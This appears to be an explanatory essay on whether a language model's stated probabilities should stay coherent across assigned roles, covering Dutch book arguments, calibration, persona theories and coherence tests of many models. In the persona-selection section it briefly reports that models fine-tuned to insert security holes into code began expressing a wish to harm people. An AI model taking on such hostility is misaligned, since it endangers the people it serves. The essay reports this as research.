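# Should a language model's probability estimates agree across the roles it is assigned?

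## What do consistent probabilities and an assigned role mean?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. If a user asks how likely an event is, the model can answer with a number, called its stated probability. The user can also assign the model a role to play while it answers, such as a forecaster, a risk manager or a historical figure, and the stated probability may change with the role.

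Suppose a model reads a file of economic data under the instruction "you are a probabilistic forecaster" and puts the chance of a recession next year at 0.25. In a separate conversation, it reads the same file under the instruction "you are a bank's risk manager" and answers 0.40. A person who gave both answers without new information would be contradicting herself, but two people could simply disagree. Tests of consistent probabilities assume that all the answers come from one agent, so anyone who runs such a test on a language model has to decide whether the model counts as the same agent in both roles. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes fixing one role for each batch of questions, since it is not clear that answers should agree across roles.

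### The rules, and what breaking them costs

Consistent probabilities follow a few rules. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and a certainty gets 1. The probabilities of an event and its complement (rain and no rain) add up to 1. The probability that A or B happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is just P(A) + P(B) if the two cannot both happen. The conditional probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B). Someone who gives a probability of 0.25 to a recession and 0.10 to a recession in which a large bank fails must therefore give a probability of 0.40 to a large bank failing given a recession.

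A set of probabilities is coherent when one probability distribution could produce them all. A single estimate, such as 0.25 for a recession, can be unreasonable, but it can hardly be incoherent, because there is no other estimate for it to contradict.

Philosophers usually use a bet to explain why incoherence is a fault. If an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, 0.60 is a fair price, at those odds, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and for one that pays 1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one pays 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If the agent had assigned 0.4 to each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for 0.80 and collected 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each at the agent's own odds, that together guarantee the agent a loss.

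The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. Bruno de Finetti later used "coherent" as a technical term for odds that don't allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The argument rests on two theorems. The first is that any odds that break the rules of probability allow a Dutch book. The second, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, is that odds that obey the rules don't allow one, at least when the number of bets is finite. Looking for a sure loss is therefore a complete test of coherence, and it can be done without knowing whether the predicted events happened.

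The betting test can reveal incoherence even if the agent never loses money. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet, or can make a sure gain if a confused bookmaker takes the wrong side of every bet. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and the loss is easiest to defend as a symptom of that inconsistency, because the agent has put two prices on what amounts to the same thing.

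The argument only works for a single agent, though. If Ann pays 0.60 for the rain ticket and Ben pays 0.60 for the dry one, the bookmaker still makes 0.20. One of them gains 0.40 and the other loses 0.60. Ann and Ben disagreed about the weather, but neither was incoherent.

### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. In a town where it rains on 30 of every 100 days, a forecaster could announce a probability of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every morning. The two numbers add up to 1, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book from them, but the forecast for rain is three times the actual frequency.

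This forecaster lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Only 30% of the days given a 0.9 chance of rain were wet. A colleague who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated, but is little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. A second colleague says 0.6 on 40 of the days, 24 of which turn out wet, and 0.1 on the other 60, 6 of which turn out wet. Both colleagues are calibrated, but the second is more accurate because they distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't. Accuracy is commonly measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), where lower is better. The uncalibrated forecaster scores 0.57, the colleague who always says 0.3 scores 0.21, and the second colleague scores 0.15.

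More surprisingly, calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives a counterexample, adapted here to weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked for the probability of rain, a forecaster answers 0 or 1 and is always right. When asked separately for the probability that it will stay dry, the same forecaster always answers 0.5, which matches the frequency of dry days. Each kind of answer is perfectly calibrated, yet on any given day the two probabilities add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, so a bookmaker could profit daily. Calibration guarantees coherence only on average. Conversely, as Kato stresses, a predictor can pass every coherence check with answers that bear no relation to the facts, so passing means only that the answers were not refuted.

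Language models fail such checks because users normally ask about each event in a separate query and nothing makes the answers consistent with each other, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out. In one test in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The test read each answer off the probabilities of the model's first output token (a word or a piece of one). Some apparent incoherence, however, may reflect wording more than logic. The same study tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and found that its answers to two wordings of the same negated statement differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the negation error the study was meant to measure.

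Two probabilities that cannot both belong to one distribution cannot both be correct, so incoherence shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* warns that mechanically adjusting the numbers until they are consistent can improve one forecast while making the other worse. Its approach is instead to examine the evidence and reasoning behind each number.

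### How a model gets its role

Developers usually assign a role in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and that users often never see. A single sentence is enough. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" and recommends roles to focus the model's behaviour and tone. In an earlier guide, Anthropic also advertised better accuracy in work such as legal analysis and financial modelling, and a developer who assigns a role for that reason wants the answers to change.

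Users also assign roles by asking for them in the conversation ("answer as Napoleon would"). They sometimes do this unintentionally, because the tone of a long conversation can lead a model to adopt a role that nobody has named. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can give a model a more lasting character.

A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes the weights. A system prompt or a user's request changes only the text that the model continues, so the forecaster and the risk manager in the recession example can run on the same weights at the same time. The two roles don't correspond to separate hardware either. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that one processor may handle several conversations in parallel, while successive turns of a single conversation go to servers in different states.

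If several roles share the same weights, it is unclear who is giving the probability. The pseudonymous writer Janus gave an early and influential answer in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which compared a model trained to predict text to a law of physics. Such a law can produce agents and rocks without being either. On this account, the model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra, which may have beliefs and goals that the simulator lacks.

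*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar point by comparing the model to an actor who never quite settles on a part. In the paper's example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and then reveals it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never picked one. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise keeps a range of possible characters in play and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They conclude that there is no true voice underneath. However, they were writing mainly about base models, which have been trained only to predict text, and today's assistants have had a great deal of further training.

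The current version of the idea, set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, takes that further training into account. On their account, a model learns in pre-training to predict an enormous body of text, and to do that well it has to model the people and characters in it, including real authors, fictional villains, forum regulars and robots from films. In post-training, the developer rewards good replies in dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant. This stage mostly selects and refines a character that the model has already learned, much as evidence updates a belief. The model starts with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example, an input x paired with a reply y, raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have answered x with y and lowers the weight of the rest.

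Much of the support comes from cases where training a model on one narrow behavior unexpectedly changed others. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. Models trained to slip security holes into code began expressing a wish to harm people. This effect went away when the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code, which meant that writing it was no longer a sign of bad character. Most of these results were known before anyone wrote the account down, which weakens them as tests of it. One could also argue that insecure code mostly comes from careless people who mean well, so the model should have stayed harmless, though the bird result is harder to explain away.

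Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, because post-training leaves a spread of possible Assistants, which the prompt narrows further. A role instruction is then more evidence about who is speaking, so 0.25 could be a good prediction of what a forecaster would say, and 0.40 of what a risk manager would say. But their account leaves open whether "you are a risk manager" replaces the Assistant with a different character or gets the same Assistant to do a risk manager's job. It therefore helps to distinguish the role, which is the part the instruction names, from the persona, which is the character the model in fact behaves as, even when nobody assigns a role. Marks and colleagues also do not claim that the persona explains everything, and they treat it as an open question whether the underlying network has any agency of its own.

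### What a stated probability reports

The model's answer of 0.25 may not be its credence, or degree of belief, since even a person's stated probability can differ from what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone forced to quote odds on a mathematical statement she cannot settle. Any quote strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss against a bettor who knows the answer, so she may do better to gamble on 0 or 1, even though 0.5 better reflects her evidence.

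With language models there are further difficulties, besides the doubt whether they have credences at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, start from the way a reply comes about. The network gives every possible next token a raw score x, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

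T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose only two replies are possible, "70%" and "60%", and the score of the first is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "70%" in about 73 runs out of 100. At 0.5 it does so in about 88, and at 2 in about 62. A single reply is therefore partly random, and the spread over many replies depends on a setting outside the model. Keeling and Street allow that sampling many times at a temperature of 1, with no token ruled out, would remove the distortion. But they see no established reason to think the resulting spread would reveal a credence.

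The difficulty most relevant to roles is imitation. A model could produce well-calibrated probabilities by copying how a well-calibrated person talks, and telling it to be a forecaster encourages this. Its estimate would then be what such a person would say, and could be excellent even if no one, including the model, believed it.

Experiments on whether models act on their stated confidence have had mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models still answered almost as often, even where their stated confidence was informative. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Stated confidence therefore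 has some connection with behaviour, though it may measure commitment more than probability.

The best evidence that it can work like a credence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder gave each of nine models 16 prompts per case, with 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden identities, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, many of them with stated payoffs. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the replies, could predict the others. For the most capable models it could, and a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other replies. Weak models did much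 worse, and their decisions changed when the same payoffs were framed differently, for instance as a bet. This may partly explain the earlier penalty experiment's poor results. However, the prompts varied the question and the payoffs but not the role, so a number that stayed steady across them could still change with the role.

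## How is consistency tested within a single role, such as a forecaster?

A coherence test needs a set of answers that should be consistent with one another. Andrews gets such a set by asking every question under the same role, such as a weather forecaster. He leaves open whether answers should also agree across roles.

The tester then builds the events. Andrews builds them from atoms, which are outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. For rain tomorrow in Boston and New York, there are four atoms: rain in both cities, in Boston only, in New York only, and in neither. "Rain in Boston" consists of the atoms "both" and "Boston only". The tester therefore knows how all the events relate before asking anything.

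### Finding the sure profit

Suppose the tester asks about n events, E_1 to E_n, built from m atoms, ω_1 to ω_m. The model's stated probability for E_i is p_i. The number M_ij is 1 if atom ω_j is part of E_i and 0 otherwise.

A bettor can buy or sell tickets at the model's stated probabilities. A ticket on E_i costs p_i and pays 1 if E_i happens. Let b_i be the number of tickets the bettor buys on E_i, with a negative number for tickets sold. If ω_j is the true outcome, the bettor's profit is

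Π_j = Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i)

The arbitrage profit is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee:

L(p) = max_b min_j Π_j, where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum is taken over all the sets of bets the bettor could place. Without the limit on the total stake, Σ_i |b_i|, a bettor with any sure profit could double it by doubling every bet. Computers can find L(p) quickly because the problem is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity under linear limits.

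L(p) is zero exactly when some probability distribution over the atoms gives every event its stated probability. This is de Finetti's theorem, which combines the two Dutch book theorems. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that one half follows from considering expectations. If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated odds has an expected profit of zero. Any combination of these bets does too, so none can make a profit in every outcome.

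The other half is that a sure profit exists whenever no distribution fits. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, get there by replacing the worst single outcome with the worst distribution π over outcomes. This leaves the bettor's guarantee unchanged, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. The minimax theorem then lets them reverse the order of the maximum and the minimum, which gives

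L(p) = min_π max_i |Σ_j M_ij π_j − p_i|

The sum is the probability of E_i under π. The arbitrage profit L(p) is therefore also the distance from the model's answers to the closest coherent set of probabilities, measured by the largest correction any single answer needs. If no distribution fits the answers, L(p) is above zero.

Andrews and Sarkar work through a particularly incoherent case from their own data. Asked about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either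 narrow range, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third; otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor therefore keeps 0.0111 in every case, or about 1.1% of the total stake. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount closes the gap.

If L(p) is zero, some probability distribution produces all the model's answers, so they would pass any other coherence check too. A tester who checks only selected rules can miss inconsistencies. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to each of four non-overlapping ranges that cover all possible returns, and 0.7 to the complement of each. Every range and its complement add up to 1, so a check on complements finds nothing wrong, but the four ranges add up to 1.2. A bettor who sells the model a quarter of a ticket on each range collects 0.30 and pays out 0.25, and the linear program would find this bet.

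The guarantee covers only the answers in the batch, given at a single moment. Adding events to the batch can raise L(p) but never lower it, so a low score on a short list of questions is weak evidence of consistency. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that an agent can revise its probabilities by any rule and still avoid a sure loss on bets at the new probabilities, as long as those are coherent with one another. The questions in a batch must therefore all be answered from the same evidence, and a pass doesn't show how the model learns from new evidence.

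### Earlier tests of chosen rules

Before the linear program came into use for language models, researchers picked rules of probability and checked them separately. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather on a random day in England. Every query carried the same system message, which asked for the model's own subjective estimate but named no role. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

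P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

No model was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. As in human subjects, a sum drifted further above zero the more its positive terms outnumbered its negative ones. One explanation is that each answer gets pulled toward 0.5. For example, a model might report 0.8q + 0.1 whenever its underlying estimate is q. It would then report coherent estimates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for the three terms above as 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, making the sum 0.10 instead of 0. Zhu and Griffiths suspected that the pull comes from training on next-word prediction, which all four models share.

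In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules on the kind of questions forecasters face, taken from prediction markets and news articles. Besides the complement rule, these included giving the same probability to two phrasings of one question, never giving an event a higher probability than something it implies, and making P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(A and B). They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement. On market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the complement checks, 56% of the rephrasing checks and 27% of the implication checks.

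The profit measure gives more weight than L(p) to errors near 0 and 1, which matters for rare events. This is because the bettor trades with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For example, a forecaster might give an event and its complement probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, or of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, and L(p) is 0.05 for both. The profit measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. It seems the better choice for a question about a disaster, where the difference between 0.01 and 0.11 could change a decision. L(p) has the advantage of covering the whole batch with one number.

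Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across the models they tested, violations of the conditional rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions. Other rules were much less informative. For complements, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions. They acknowledge that some of the relationship may reflect better models doing better at everything.

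A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the rules for complements and rephrasing. The linear program would detect the inconsistency on any batch with three or more mutually exclusive outcomes. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that it would not detect a forecaster that put all its probability on a single arbitrary outcome. Matta, Naphade and Zou therefore score faithfulness and usefulness as well as coherence in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, and find that common ways of estimating a model's confidence violate their conditions while appearing well calibrated.

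### Fifteen models as forecasters

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every query began with "You are a probabilistic forecaster" and an instruction to estimate the event from the information supplied. The model then saw a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without the company's name, and estimated the probability of one event on the next day. Each event was the return falling in one or more of four ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. The ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Each of the 14 questions went to a separate session with no access to the other answers. Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 combinations of a stock and a date.

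The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994, which means that on an average stock-day at least one of its 14 answers would have had to move by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a sure profit of at least 0.1% on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 1% on six. Rounding cannot explain this, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Randomness explains little of it, because when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, 95% of its answers were identical in all five.

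Coherence varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Accuracy probably varied so little partly because nobody can predict the next day's stock return much better than its past frequencies allow. In a field where knowledge matters more, accuracy could vary more and its relationship with coherence could be different.

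GPT-OSS-120B was less consistent when questions linked several events. Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks at once and asked about each separately, then about combinations, such as both returns falling below −1. Adding the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit in the basic test. Enlarging a batch cannot lower the profit, so they also compared batches of equal size. Each held eight events, four about one stock alone and four about both. In the linked batches, the four combinations added up exactly to one of the single-stock events, so the model's probabilities had to satisfy one more equation. In the other batches, the combinations were spread out and did not add up to a single-stock event. Profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked batches, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

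But when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single query, the incoherence fell to about the level of rounding error. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about world events. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and rule they tested, more than half of the cases in separate chats contained a violation. In a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. They counted even the smallest deviation as a violation, so these rates are not comparable with the failure rates for o1-mini.

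These models evidently can follow the rules of probability when related questions appear in the same dialogue. But a model with its previous answer of 0.30 in context can produce 0.70 for the complement by subtraction, without reassessing the original estimate. Filbry and colleagues therefore treat coherence within one dialogue as a weaker claim than coherence across separate sessions, which are also closer to how people normally use these systems.

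### Telling incoherence from noise

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule that requires more reasoning, the law of total probability. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Some papers are careful and others careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. Let X be the closure of the plant, and let z stand for the two possibilities that one paper, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The law is

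P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X given z)

In this item, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law therefore gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, and a coherent model that gave these answers would also say 0.307 when asked directly about the closure. Potash put each question in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with D, the total built from its other answers. The residual r is the gap between them in log-odds:

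r = logit P(X) − logit D, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can arise in two ways. The model may hold judgments that conflict, or its answers may shift with the wording of the question, so that any one comparison comes out uneven by chance. To separate these, Potash asked some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that") and wrote the residual for item i in wording k as

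r_ik = μ_i + e_ik

Here μ_i is the item's lasting gap and e_ik is noise with variance σ². If an item's three residuals are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average to zero and the item shows only noise. If they are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, there is a gap that no rewording removes. The spread among the three wordings, averaged over all items, gives an estimate of σ². An average of three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so Potash subtracts it:

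(persistent gap)² = average over items of (mean residual)² − σ²/3

The table below shows the results for seven models in log-odds. The average gap uses a larger set of items and a different kind of average, so models are best compared within a column.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
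| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap and nearly the same noise, but most of GLM's gap seems to come from unstable answers. A user could reduce GLM's gap by asking several times and averaging the answers, but Gemini's would remain. The intervals are wide because they rest on 83 comparisons, so the contrast between these two models is suggestive at best.

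Potash found almost no incoherence when the question stated every number and the model only had to calculate. Incoherence grew when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful") and when the event depended on several claims at once. The models' probabilities for complementary alternatives, such as careful and careless, added up to almost exactly 1, so checking only those sums would have missed most of the incoherence. Longer reasoning did not reduce incoherence in comparisons between models or between wordings of the same question.

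The direction of the residuals also differed between models. Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the totals built from its other answers, while Gemini's tended to be lower. This is hard to reconcile with the single shared bias that Zhu and Griffiths found in four older models. So is the stock example, where the two narrow ranges added up to less than the wide one, because a pull toward 0.5 would have made them add up to more. The tests used different rules, so this doesn't refute the older finding, but current models may well be incoherent in different ways.

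Direct answers tended to be less accurate when the residual was large. In every model, their average error was two to five times as large where the residual exceeded 0.5 as where it was below 0.1. Part of this is automatic, since two conflicting numbers can't both be right. The less accurate number was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the total for Claude Haiku.

Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting any resulting violation against the model, whereas Potash in effect excuses noise from rewording. De Finetti's theorem supports Andrews, because two prices for one event allow a sure profit no matter why they differ. Noise also harms someone who asks once and acts on the answer as much as a lasting conflict does. Separating noise from lasting conflict is more useful to someone deciding what to do about the failure, since averaging works only on noise.

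### What a fixed role secures

Andrews gives only a cautious reason for fixing the role, but there are others. The Dutch book argument requires a single agent, which a fixed role provides, if only by stipulation. A fixed role also holds the task constant. A risk manager may have reason to quote a cautious figure that a forecaster should not, so their figures could differ because their tasks differ, even if the underlying estimates agree. With the agent and task fixed, an inconsistency comes from either the model's judgments or something incidental in how the questions were presented.

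In another part of their experiment, Andrews and Sarkar kept the forecaster instruction and added one of seven user remarks to every query. Most of the remarks raised GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit significantly, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. Even mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% raised it. The largest increases came when the user felt optimistic about the stock, or said they knew nothing about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

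Even if a user's optimism is weak evidence about the stock, it should move all 14 answers together and leave them coherent, but here the answers became inconsistent. The gut feeling probably had this effect because the remark accompanied each question separately, so the user in effect suggested 70% for a range and 70% for its complement. A model that moved both answers toward 0.70, say from 0.20 to 0.30 and from 0.80 to 0.78, would give probabilities that sum to 1.08 instead of 1.

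Useful information could also make the model less coherent. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Telling the model how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself made it less coherent, perhaps because a miscount in one session need not recur in the next. All these variations used one model and one kind of question, so the effects may differ in size for other models. They still show that a model's answers can change when its role instruction stays the same. An anxious or excited user may also shift the model's persona despite the instruction, and a coherence score cannot distinguish such a shift from an ordinary error.

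A pass in one role also logically implies nothing about any other role, because the linear program uses only the numbers in the batch. A model could give recession and no recession coherent probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 as a forecaster, then give them 0.40 and 0.75 as a risk manager, which sum to more than 1. A company that deploys a model as a risk manager therefore has to test it in that role. There is some evidence that consistency does vary by role. Andrews cites an experiment by Wen (2025) on spending choices, which count as consistent if a single set of preferences could explain them all. Assigning models a specialist persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their choices substantially less consistent.

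Several of the tests described here did not assign the model a role, so they tested its default persona. Potash's system prompt told the model to use only the information provided and to answer with a probability, and Zhu and Griffiths used a similar one. Forecasters also estimate probabilities, but treating these results as evidence about a forecaster role assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not the prompt names that role.

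*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 100 forecasting questions under 38 prompts. The plainest prompt only asked for a probability, and another added a short superforecaster persona, modelled on people with exceptional forecasting records. The average forecast was 45.3% under both prompts, and accuracy was practically the same. But the superforecaster's answers were on average 17.1 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt, so individual answers must have differed by several points. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, which changes the method but not the role, moved answers further still, to 19.9 points from 50%, and made them less accurate. A tester's view of whether the role had changed would determine whether some of the differences between these prompts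 counted as incoherence or legitimate variety.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested four small open models on the same statements in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Within a format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024, although the probabilities given to a statement and its negation were still inconsistent fairly often. By trading one format against the other, a bettor could make an average guaranteed profit of between 0.02 and 0.15, depending on the model. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a low profit within a format partly because its answers were extremely confident, and answers close to 0 or 1 can satisfy most of the checks whether or not they are right.

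The gap between formats counts as a fault only if the tester applies the law of one price, which requires a proposition to get the same probability in every context declared equivalent. Dragonevskiy lets whoever deploys the system declare which contexts are equivalent. Russian and English versions of a question are easy to declare equivalent, because the language of a question is not evidence about the answer. It is harder to decide for "you are a probabilistic forecaster" and "you are a cautious forecaster", which might assign one role or two. The tester should settle this before seeing any answers, because splitting one role into two afterwards could excuse almost any failure.

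## If two roles give different probabilities, has anything gone wrong?

Suppose a bank uses one model as both a forecaster and a risk officer, and gives it the same file on a large borrower in each role. The forecaster puts the probability that the borrower defaults within a year at 0.30 and the probability that it doesn't at 0.70. The risk officer puts them at 0.45 and 0.55. Each pair is coherent, so checking either role alone would reveal no error. But a bettor who can trade with both roles at their stated probabilities can buy a ticket that pays 1 on default from the forecaster for 0.30 and sell an identical ticket to the risk officer for 0.45. The table shows what each role gains or loses.

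| | Borrower defaults | Borrower does not default |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, sells at 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Risk officer, buys at 0.45 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| Both together | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The bettor makes 0.15 whatever the borrower does. The bettor needs two tickets to do this, so the profit is 0.075 per unit of total stake. That is also how far each answer would have to move for both to equal 0.375.

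The model has no money, so whoever honours its bets bears the loss. If the two roles work for different banks, each bank has made an ordinary gamble that it could win or lose. If both work for the same bank, that bank loses 0.15 whether or not the default happens. A bank can make the same two bets in its normal business. If its traders sell protection against the default at the forecaster's price while its lending department buys protection at the risk officer's higher price, the two trades cancel, and the bank has paid the difference for no net protection.

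### One bank account, two opinions

In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), the philosopher David Christensen describes a couple in the same position. The husband thinks the chance of rain today is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. He bets a bookmaker $3 against $1 that it will stay dry, and she bets the same bookmaker $2 against $2 that it will rain. Each spouse has good reason to think the bet fair. If it rains, he loses $3 and she wins $2. If it stays dry, he wins $1 and she loses $2. Their joint account loses $1 either way, yet Christensen sees nothing irrational in a couple disagreeing about the weather.

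Christensen was responding to a Dutch book argument about one person at different times. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, illustrate it with a Mars rover. Someone who gives the rover a 40% chance of launching and a 30% chance of landing safely should think it has a 75% chance of landing if it launches. She would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if it lands, with a refund if it never launches. If the rover launches and she then thinks a landing only 50% likely, she will sell the ticket back for $50 and lose $25. With a small side bet on the launch, the bookmaker can make her lose even if the rover stays on the ground. Many philosophers conclude that a rational person's new probabilities must match her old conditional ones. Christensen replied that her earlier and later selves are in the same position as the couple. If the couple may disagree without being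 irrational, her sure loss does not show that she was irrational either.

Darrell Rowbottom, whom Easwaran and Stern quote, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that the couple share an account and can talk to each other, so it would be strange to call them rational if they went on making such bets. Easwaran and Stern's view is closer to Rowbottom's, but they hold that people have reason to make their credences cohere to the extent that they share something they value and are able to coordinate. They say the same of one person's successive selves. The couple can disagree about rain in the shop's car park without any trouble, but once they are inside shopping for that evening's dinner, it is a problem if one buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic and the other buys a roast to eat by the fire.

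People have reason to make their probabilities agree only if they share an interest and can coordinate. Easwaran and Stern imagine two congressmen from the same party, Paul and Mitch, who give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to a rise in the stock market. Each makes a bet that gains the party one point in the polls if his view is right and loses it two if he is wrong, so together they lose the party a point whatever the market does. They should have talked to each other to avoid that loss. But if Paul's bets combined in the same way with those of a member of the opposing party, she would have no reason to mind. Nor would it be irrational for a billionaire donor to make such bets if he shared Paul's aims but could not legally discuss strategy with him.

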